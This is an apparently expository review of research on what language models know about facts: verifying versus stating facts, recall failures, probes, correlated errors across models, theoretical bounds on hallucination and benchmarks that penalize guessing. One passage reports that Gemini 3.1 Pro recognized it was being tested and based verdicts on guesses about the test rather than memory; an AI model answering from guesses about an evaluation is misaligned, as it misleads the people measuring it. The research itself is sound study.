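Stock prices presumably receive the most coverage and lottery numbers the least, and recent events presumably receive more than old ones. Models could neither state nor check facts that had very little coverage. They could check facts with more coverage better than they could state them, and they could do both once coverage was high enough. They could do both for stock prices from earlier years than for basketball scores, and they never fully could for lottery numbers.

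This order matches the experiment with invented facts, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret because the published comparison of models subtracts generation accuracy from balanced verification accuracy without correcting for chance. Suppose a model correctly verifies every fact that it can state and guesses on the rest with 50% accuracy. Its verification accuracy will be halfway between its generation accuracy and 100%, even though it recognizes nothing that it cannot produce. The last column of the table gives this figure, calculated from the published generation accuracies. All values are percentages averaged over the three kinds of events.

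| Model | Generation | Verification | Verification expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45 | 73 | 72.5 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30 | 63 | 65 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0 | 39 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 83 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 82 | 81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 67 | 68 |

The last two columns nearly match for every model except GPT 5.4 nano, which verified worse than chance. The averages therefore provide no evidence that these models recognize facts they cannot state. They could still hide a gap in some years if verification was below chance in others.

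Some of the difference between the open-question and verification scores comes from refusals. GPT 5.4 nano refused most of the open questions on less-covered events, and refusals account for much of GPT 5.4 mini's failure on lottery numbers. None of the models refused a verification question.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also showed signs of recognizing the test. In one response about a lottery draw from 2002, it reasoned that the numbers were probably made up to test for hallucination. In another, it assumed that statements in such prompts are usually historically accurate. It based both verdicts on guesses about the test rather than memory of the numbers.

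An earlier study, *Mind the Gap* (2024), found no useful gap on factual questions. It had Qwen-2 models answer trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset, then used each model's own judgments to filter its answers. Filtering improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. According to the study, checking adds little because answering and checking both depend on whether the model has learned the fact.

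Davidson and colleagues reply that the gap may already have closed for facts with enough coverage. But the largest Qwen-2 model answered only 41% of the questions correctly, so it was still far from stating many of the facts reliably. The difference in method is a more convincing explanation. *Mind the Gap* tested models on their own answers, which include the errors they rate most plausible, whereas Davidson and colleagues supplied the false candidates.

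### A dispute over a basketball score

Davidson and colleagues illustrate how verification can be useful with an example in which Alice and Bob disagree about the score of a 2013 NBA game, and Alice is right. For games from this period, GPT 5.4 stated the correct score 50% of the time, accepted true scores 80% of the time and rejected false ones 88% of the time. If Alice and Bob ask it to check each score separately, and the two verdicts are independent, there are four possible outcomes.

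| Scores that GPT 5.4 accepts | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only Alice's | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| Only Bob's | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| Both | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| Neither | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

In 27% of cases the checks don't settle the dispute. When they do, Alice wins about 97% of the time. These figures treat the two verdicts as independent, but one may well depend on the other. With the same acceptance and rejection rates, the probability that GPT 5.4 accepts only Alice's score could be anywhere from 68% to 80%, and the probability that it accepts only Bob's could be anywhere from 0% to 12%.

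These games do suggest some real recognition. GPT 5.4's balanced accuracy was 84%, compared with the 75% expected if it could verify only the scores it could state and guessed on the rest. But the sample is small, and the margins of error on the three rates are 5 to 7 percentage points.

The false scores in the test were also random alterations. A person in Bob's position might instead remember the score of another game between the same teams, which could be harder for the model to reject.

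### Songs from neighbouring weeks

The researchers tested this kind of near miss with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly ranking of popular songs in the United States. They asked whether a song held a certain position in a certain week. The false claims used either a random song from the top ten or the song that held the same position up to five weeks earlier or later.

Models rejected the songs from neighbouring weeks less often. After adjustment for the year and the distance in weeks, the odds of rejection were about 40% lower for both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The effect was strongest for songs one week away.

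Davidson and colleagues interpret this as a remnant of the multi-verse state. That interpretation fits GPT 5.4, which had more trouble with songs from earlier weeks, better than it fits Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash confused earlier and later weeks about equally, which looks more like uncertainty about dates than a failure to discard an old fact. Besides, each chart remains correct for its own week after a new one comes out, so the models have to keep all of them and match each to its date.

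### Smaller models and more reasoning

Developers often make smaller models by distillation, training them to imitate a larger one. In both families, the smaller models correctly stated few facts that the largest had got wrong. The uncorrected gap widened as models shrank, from 28 to 39 percentage points for GPT 5.4 and from 18 to 31 for Gemini 3. Guessing would produce most of this widening, because a model that can state fewer facts has more to guess at. GPT 5.4 nano has the widest gap, though its verification is worse than chance.

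The change in affirmation bias is more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted true statements and rejected false ones at almost the same rate, but the bias was 14 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 22 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. All three sizes of GPT 5.4 had a bias between 18 and 20 points. Distillation may not be the only cause of the increase in Gemini's bias, since the models also differ in other ways, such as Flash Lite storing its weights at lower precision.

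Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium hardly changed how many facts any model could state, but it did change which claims the OpenAI models accepted. GPT 5.4 went from accepting 82% of true statements to 90%, and from rejecting 64% of false ones to 61%. Its affirmation bias therefore rose from 18 to 29 points, while GPT 5.4 mini's rose from 18 to 49. In Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the bias disappeared, but only because the model accepted fewer true statements while rejecting more false ones, and its balanced accuracy fell. The study did not test these models with no reasoning or with high effort, so it does not show whether a larger change would help.

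### Errors that different models share

A model from another company is a useful check only if it does not make the same mistakes. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false statement in 3.0% of cases for stock prices, 17.2% for basketball and 40.2% for the lottery. These are 3.3, 2.3 and 1.4 times the rates expected if the models' errors were independent.

Part of this excess may arise only because the same questions are hard for both models. Suppose two models each fail on half of old games, independently of each other, and never fail on recent ones. If half the games are old, each model has an error rate of 25%, and multiplying the two rates predicts that both will fail on 6.25% of games. Both actually fail on 12.5%, twice the prediction, even though they share no false beliefs.

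Multiple-choice tests provide better evidence because they show whether two models pick the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. But some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree more than 33% of the time.

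Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, account for this by using other models' wrong answers to estimate how tempting each option is. Among 38 models on ten benchmarks, shared errors were still more common than expected by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing patterns and 0.086 for the least similar. They still treat the two models' chances of being wrong on a question as independent, so shared difficulty could explain some of the remaining agreement.

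Shared errors limit how accurate a vote among models can be. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

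## Is the correct answer missing from the model or only hard to produce?

Some answers are missing from the model and others are only hard to produce, in proportions that depend on the model and the facts. Small models lack many well-documented facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95–98% of a set of Wikipedia facts when shown the passage leading up to each one, but failed on a quarter to a third of the set when asked ordinary questions without reasoning first. Part of that difference comes from a strict definition of knowing a fact. The set also favoured facts that models were likely to have learned.

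### Errors on questions a model can answer

To separate missing knowledge from error, Simhi and colleagues first asked a model each trivia question six times in the same format. They took the most probable answer once and sampled five more with some randomness. They counted the knowledge as present if all six answers matched the reference answer and as missing if none did. They set aside questions with mixed results.

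*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same three models of 7 to 9 billion weights, reports that the models got some of their six answers right and others wrong on under 6% of questions. They got all six right on about two thirds of the questions in the TriviaQA dataset and about a third of those in Natural Questions.

The 2024 study then repeated the "known" questions with different surrounding text. One version asked for accurate answers, and another imitated a particular character's way of speaking. A third described two students who only needed to pass a test, and a fourth began with other questions that had been given false answers. The models now got 4% to 24% of the known questions wrong. The version with false answers usually produced the most errors, but even the one that asked for accuracy produced errors on 4% to 12%. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, changed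 its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. The version that asked for accuracy also contained one worked example instead of three, so the request itself may not have caused the errors.

Adding an instruction to be factual despite any problems in the text fixed 9% to 51% of the errors on known questions but at most 3.2% of those on unknown ones. *HACK* reports a similar contrast for steering, which shifts a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) in a direction associated with correct answers. Steering fixed 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones.

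This contrast is partly a result of how the researchers formed the groups. They chose the known questions because the model had answered them correctly under another prompt, so changing the prompt again was likely to restore some of those answers. Also, six failures in one format are weak evidence that a fact is missing from the weights.

### Certain and wrong

Models are sometimes highly certain of a wrong answer even when they know the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the difference between that probability and the next most probable token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors fell on the certain side of the cut-off, so a filter that removes uncertain answers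 would miss them.

The word "certain" sometimes overstates the model's confidence. In one test of the base version of Mistral-7B, an error counted as certain if its first-token probability was above 0.5, and about 20% of errors met that threshold. The evidence is stronger for the version trained to follow instructions, where about 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

The certain errors also recurred when the prompt changed. Of the TriviaQA questions that Llama got wrong with certainty under at least one of two prompts, it got 27% wrong with certainty under both. The overlap was only 4% for random sets of errors of the same size, so the certain errors are not just random slips.

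### Correct answers that a model never gives

A model's own answers reveal little about facts that it almost never states. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore define knowledge by how a model ranks candidate answers. They pair every correct candidate with every incorrect one and calculate

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

This is an AUROC for a single question, except that ties get no credit. K depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the model's token probabilities, either for the answer itself or for "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the model's activations whether an answer is correct.

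In one example, Gemma-2-9B had to name the maker of the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. There were two correct candidates, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

| Score | Top-ranked answer | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
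| Probability of "True" | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

The full study covered three models of 7 to 9 billion weights and about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers drew 1,000 answers to each question from each model. The probe outperformed every external score for all models and question types, by an average of 40%. This difference is relative, so if the best external score ranked half the pairs correctly, a probe that was 40% better would rank 70% correctly. The advantage averaged 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

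The best external score was always the probability of "True". So even without a probe, the models judged answers better than their probabilities of generating those answers would suggest.

When the reference answer was not among the 1,000 attempts, the researchers added it to the candidates. In 9% of questions, the probe then ranked it above every incorrect candidate, although the model had produced no correct answer. The figure was 7.2% when the test also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 1%.

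The added answers came from a database, while the other answers came from the model, and the probe may respond to that difference. A good control would be to add a false answer that the model also never generates and count how often the probe ranks it first.

Because the model never generates these answers, it can gain only so much from many attempts. Taking the most probable token at each step gave an average accuracy of 21.2%. Choosing the attempt that the probe scored highest out of 1,000 raised it to 23.7%, and adding the missing reference answers raised it to 32.0%. Choosing a correct attempt whenever there was one would have given 44.3% without any added answers, so the probe also failed to select many correct answers that the model did generate, though some of those were probably lucky guesses.

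### Five profiles of a fact

Probes need access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give. Calderon and colleagues used only questions and answers, so they could include commercial models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and used a language model to write ten questions about each. Thirteen models answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without, producing more than four million answers.

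One fact is that bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. In both encoding tasks, the model sees the Wikipedia passage up to Paterson's name. It then continues the text in one task and answers a question about who the bassist was in the other.

Four more questions test whether the model knows the fact without the passage. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, and two reverse questions ask which band he formed with the others. In each pair, one question is worded much like Wikipedia and the other is more conversational.

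A model passes each of these six tasks if a majority of its answers are correct. It has encoded a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tasks, and it knows the fact if it passes all four knowledge questions. Encoding is always measured without thinking, so the model has less chance to work out a fact it has not stored. These tests sort facts into five profiles, shown here as percentages for five of the models.

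| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded, known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Encoded, known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Encoded, not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Not encoded, known only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Not encoded, not known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

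Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded nearly all the facts, but without thinking they could not recall 26% and 34% of them, respectively. With thinking, they still could not recall 11% and 12%. In the Gemma family, larger models had encoded far more facts, but the share of facts they had encoded but could not recall also grew. GPT-5.2, though newer, had encoded and recalled fewer facts than GPT-5.

The difficulty with rare facts was mainly in recalling them. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least visited fifth and 84.6% of those from the most visited fifth.

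### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four knowledge questions. This difference would produce a gap even if all six tasks were equally hard. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each task, independently of the others. It will pass at least one encoding task 99% of the time (1 − 0.1²), but all four knowledge questions only 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

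Results on the same fact are not independent, so the actual effect should be smaller, but it is visible in the published figures. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. Requiring success in both directions roughly doubles the share of encoded facts that count as not recalled, from 17% to about 35%.

The remaining 17% is better evidence of a recall problem, since direct questions have the same answer as the encoding tasks. Even here, the passage, which is typically about 100 words long, could contain clues that help the model guess the answer rather than recall it. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing answers that are hard to guess from the passage. They also found that encoding stayed nearly saturated in the leading models when they required almost every answer to be correct.

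The choice of facts limits the result more seriously. The researchers chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that they could study small models too. They also dropped more than half of an initial 5,000 candidates, mostly because the questions were unsuitable. The finding that leading models have encoded 95–98% of facts applies to this selection from an encyclopedia that developers probably prioritize in training. We can't assume the same share for facts in a local newspaper or facts users ask about.

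### Reverse questions in multiple choice

Models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail when given B and asked for A, a weakness known as the reversal curse. In Calderon and colleagues' test, all but one of the models did worse on reverse questions. Larger models got only the reverse questions wrong for 40% to 50% of the facts that counted as unknown.

The difference disappeared in multiple choice. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but fail to retrieve it in one.

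But multiple choice also lets a model answer a reverse question using the direction it learned. If the options for Bobby Paterson's band include Love and Money, the model can go from the band to its bassist and check whether the name matches. The result shows that the weights hold the fact in a usable form, but not that they hold it in both directions.

### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Thinking helped mainly with facts the models had encoded. When they used thinking, models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Most of the facts require no chain of inference, so the most likely explanation is that thinking helps with retrieval. The benefit may depend on training, since prompting the Gemma models to reason step by step produced more occasional successes but less consistent answers.

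*Thinking to Recall* tests how this works in models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. In one experiment, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the length of the original reasoning. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly on a single attempt.

| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
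|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| Repeated filler | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary reasoning | 27.9 | 56.9 |

The filler provided most of the gain on a single attempt, although it contained no information. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the extra computation seems to matter. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

The content of the reasoning mattered more when the researchers gave the model up to 100 attempts and counted a question as solved if any answer was right. They extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the rest back to the model with reasoning switched off. This list recovered most of the benefit of reasoning and worked better than meaningless text of similar length. For example, the model first gave a wrong name when asked for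 the tenth king of Nepal, but it answered correctly after reading a list of the first nine.

Recalling related facts can also make a model's answer worse when some of those facts are false. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right in 41.4% of attempts in which all the recalled facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. A difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question, so question difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap.

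Keeping only attempts that recalled facts, all of which were true, raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. A model with web search verified the facts, so this was not a self-check from memory.

### Supplying the first token

People with a word on the tip of their tongue often find it when they hear its first sound. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar cue in language models by placing the first token of the correct answer at the start of the response and letting the model continue.

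The tests covered 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion weights, and three sets of English trivia questions. Only answers of at least two tokens were counted, so that the cue was never the whole answer. Giving a model the first token of the correct answer corrected between a fifth and a half of its errors, and 40% to 50% for all but the three least accurate models. A random token lowered accuracy in every model, so simply starting the response for the model does not explain the gain.

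Many errors seem to arise at the start of an answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, supplying only the first token of the correct answer corrected more errors than all longer cues combined. The model's uncertainty was also highest at the first token, and its uncertainty there predicted errors nearly as well as its average uncertainty over the whole answer.

### Does the token give the answer away?

The cue gives information about the answer, so a corrected answer does not prove that the model had encoded the fact. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" might guess Paris. On the English questions, longer first tokens helped more, which suggests that this information contributes to the gains. In Russian, where the first token is often a single letter, the gains were among the smallest of the seven languages tested.

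Sok and colleagues first compared the cue with what the models could do without it. When Llama-3.1-8B reasoned through each question 16 times, it found the right answer at least once for 77% of the errors that the cue corrects. But it also did so for 59% of all its errors, so the overlap is only moderately greater than expected by chance. At least one success in 16 is also much weaker evidence that the model encodes the answer than the majority that Calderon and colleagues require.

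The crossed-cue control addresses the objection more directly by pairing questions whose answers are of the same type, such as two cities, and swapping the first tokens of the answers. If one answer is Paris and the other London, the model answers each question twice, once starting from "P" and once from "L". Each token is right for one question and wrong for the other, so any general effect of the token cancels out.

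They used only questions for which the model's leading candidates did not include the correct start. They also matched the two starts so that their initial probabilities under the model differed by a factor of at most 2.7. If the cue only supplied information, the model should continue from either start with similar confidence.

The four models tested were more confident after the correct start in 60% to 67% of cases, where chance is 50%. The result held for Llama-3.1-8B when the researchers matched answer types more finely. The models abandoned their original answers about equally often after either start, so that measure was of little use.

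This shows that some of the corrections use stored knowledge, but the preference is modest. A model that recognized the correct start in 20% to 33% of cases and was no better than chance in the rest would produce the same figures. The control therefore does not show that most of the corrected errors were recall failures.

Models also rarely find the right start on their own. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B answer each question 36 times, starting with a different character each time, and choose the answer it scored highest. At least one candidate was correct for two thirds of the questions, but this method improved results only about as much as beam search did. The model was usually more confident when continuing from its own wrong start than from the correct one, though it could often distinguish the correct start from an arbitrary wrong one.

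### Facts that the weights do not hold

If nobody has ever published a person's birthday, no model can have encoded it. Such a date is useful for judging tests of whether a model contains an answer, because any apparent knowledge of it must be luck, as when a model that spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates happens to pick the right one.

| Test | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.3% |
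| One attempt after a cue that gives the month | About 3% |
| At least one success in 100 attempts | 24% |
| At least one success in 1,000 attempts | 94% |
| More than half of eight attempts correct | Practically zero |

Counting any success among many attempts can thus make a model appear to have facts it lacks, especially when there are few plausible answers. A cue can have the same effect to a lesser extent. Calderon and colleagues' majority rule largely avoids this problem, so their rate of encoding failures is the best available estimate of missing facts. It ranges from under 2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 85% for the smallest Gemma model, but covers only facts that Wikipedia contains.

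Even these failures may include some facts stored in the weights, because the model recalled a few of them by thinking. It is also unclear whether a fact that appears only once in the training text leaves a usable trace.

A search can supply a missing fact if somebody has recorded it. If a person's birthday isn't recorded anywhere, the model should abstain. Whether it does depends on what its training rewarded and on whether its internal processing detects that the person is unfamiliar.

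## Do training and grading reward false answers?

Most influential benchmarks reward guessing, but the evidence that this makes models confabulate is indirect. Pretraining produces false answers for a different reason, related to facts missing from the training text. Reinforcement learning can also teach models false statements from their own reasoning.

### Judging statements and generating them

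Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often a pretrained model makes false statements. The bound holds even if the training text contains no errors, and depends on how well the model's probabilities separate true statements from false ones.

The plausible statements a model could make on a topic consist of a set V of valid statements and a set E of false ones, with sizes |V| and |E|. For the birthdays of 1,000 people, V contains 1,000 statements and E contains 364,000, ignoring leap years.

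In the Is-It-Valid problem, a classifier has to label statements as valid or false. Half of the test consists of valid statements, each as frequent as it is in the body of text from which the training data come. The other half consists of false statements picked at random, all equally likely. The language model itself serves as the classifier, though nobody asks it a question. A statement counts as valid if the model's probability of generating it is above 1/|E|. The theorem is

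err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement generated by the model is false.
- err_iiv is the share of the Is-It-Valid test that the classifier gets wrong.
- |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For birthdays it is 1/364.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the source text that those statements make up.

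Suppose the source text mentions all 1,000 birthdays equally often, but the model's training data cover only 500 of them. The model gives each birthday it has learned a probability of 1/1,000, which adds up to half of its total probability. It spreads the other half evenly over the 182,500 possible statements about the remaining people, so each gets 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000. The classifier labels every false statement correctly but rejects the 500 true ones that the model never learned. These make up a quarter of the test, so err_iiv is 0.25. The learned birthdays have half of the model's probability and make up half of the source text, so δ is zero. The theorem therefore gives an error rate of at least 49.7%. The actual rate is 49.9%, because half of the model's statements are guesses and 364 out of 365 guesses are wrong.

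The proof has two parts, one for each side of the threshold. Each false statement above the threshold adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so it adds more than twice as much to err. Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the true statements it rejects. If these make up half of the source text, a calibrated model must also put half of its probability below the threshold. The true statements there can have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest of that half goes to false ones.

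Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too little total probability, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would lower the training loss, so training pushes the model towards that correction.

Post-training can break this link. Suppose the same model still states the 500 birthdays it has learned but now says "I don't know" in the other half of cases. Its error rate falls to zero. All its probability is now on statements above the threshold, which make up only half of the source text, so δ is 0.5 and the bound no longer implies any errors. To avoid these errors, a model has to depart from the statistics of the text it learned from.

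Under the theorem, a model that does poorly on this test will generate false statements unless it is badly calibrated, but a model that does well may generate them too. Suppose a model's probabilities are above the threshold for all 1,000 true birthdays and one false one. If it puts 30% of its probability on the false birthday and divides the rest among the true ones, 30% of its statements will be false. Yet the classifier gets only one of the 364,000 false statements wrong, and δ is still zero. The test picks false statements at random, so one that the model generates often counts no more than one it never generates.

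The classifier also differs from a verifier that answers a question about a claim, because the verifier's answer need not follow the probability of generating the claim, as with helium and oganesson. So a model can produce false birthdays as often as the theorem predicts and still reject them when asked whether they are true.

### Facts that appear only once

The number of facts that appear only once in the training data can be used to estimate how many facts the data leave out, an idea based on a method by Alan Turing. If many species in a sample of butterflies appear only once, the sample probably missed many more. The share of butterflies in the sample that are the only one of their species is an estimate of the probability that the next butterfly will belong to a new species. Kalai and colleagues call this probability the missing mass.

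They apply this to arbitrary facts, where each question has one correct answer and no pattern helps to find it. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If sr is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the bound is about 19% for a billion training examples but only 8% for a million. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model can get close to an error rate of sr, so the bound cannot be much higher. They cite a later study by Miao and Kearns that largely confirmed the relationship in experiments.

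A model may well remember the one-off facts themselves, but their number indicates how many other facts it never encountered. This result therefore supports missing knowledge as an explanation for false answers, and it does not depend on how the model is graded.

Errors can also arise when a model represents a problem badly. Kalai and colleagues report in their preprint that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The task is difficult partly because models read tokens rather than letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

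### Why guessing pays

Developers use post-training to reduce false answers, but models still guess. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, and all three gave wrong answers instead of responding that they did not know. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude described an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

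Kalai and colleagues argue that false answers persist because of exam-style grading, under which any guess with a chance of being right scores better on average than a blank. Of the ten benchmarks they examined from popular leaderboards, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests out of 10. But a reply that admits ignorance might still score only 3 or 4 because it does not help the user, while a fair reply that contains hallucinations can score 5 or 6.

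The size of the penalty for errors determines how confident a model should be before it answers. Let p be the probability that an answer is right and L the number of points that an error costs. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To require a confidence of t, the examiner sets L to t/(1 − t), so a required confidence of 75% means a penalty of 3 points. (The preprint gives this penalty as 2, which is a slip.)

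| Points lost for an error | Confidence required | Expected score of a guess with a 40% chance | Expected score of an answer with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −5.0 | −1.0 |

### Stating the penalty in the question

Some school and university entrance exams penalize errors and state this in the instructions. Researchers have long used penalties to evaluate models too, but usually without mentioning them in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They want developers to add open rubrics to established benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would have less influence.

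Two OpenAI models were tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first without a scoring rule and then with one that included an instruction to make their best guess. The table gives percentages of all questions.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
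| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

Without a stated rule, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes almost four times as many errors. When both models are told to guess, GPT-5-mini scores higher.

The same figures show that GPT-5-mini was good at choosing when to abstain. It got 43% of the questions it chose to answer right. When told to guess, it answered about another 62% of the full set, but the share of the set it got right rose by only 5.8 percentage points. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, so the model had mostly abstained where it would have been wrong.

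In a larger experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce confabulation on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If so, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table shows percentages without and with this check when the prompt stated no scoring rule. (The error rates are calculated from the published scores.)

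| Model | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but a developer who judged it only by accuracy would reject it for all four models. With open rubrics, the check improved scores at every tested penalty from 0 to 9 points.

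At zero penalty, abstaining made no sense, so the researchers replaced the check with one in which the model picked the better of its two answers. This raised accuracy by only one or two percentage points. The original check also helped under a one-point penalty that the prompt did not mention, so much of the benefit comes from penalizing errors rather than from announcing the penalty.

Stating the rule changed how the models answered. With a one-point penalty and no consistency check, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models remained overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

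These experiments show that changing the scoring rule can change which system looks better. The researchers changed only the prompts and the scoring, so they did not test whether models trained or selected under a different rule would confabulate less.

### What current models do when errors cost points

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it ranges from −100 to 100, and abstaining neither adds nor subtracts points. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score in the first results, published in November 2025, but it was only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

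Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, leaves out the questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon leads on this version with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. The approximate percentages below follow from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly answered or not answered |
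|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |

Which model scores higher depends on the penalty for errors. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 leads by about 9 points. With a one-point penalty per error, Carbon leads by 8. With a three-point penalty, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2, assuming their answers stayed the same.

The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, so a model with 99 right answers and one wrong one would have a rate of 100%. The rate is about 11% for Carbon and 69% for Fable 5.1.

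A low rate does not require much knowledge. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis measured the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion weights. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the current version, 4%, but its net score implies that it gets fewer than half of the questions right.

Models can become more cautious without losing accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain than Opus 4.8 did, and its rate rose by 14 points to 50%, but its net score improved by 7 points. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, extra guesses raise the net score if more than half of them are right.

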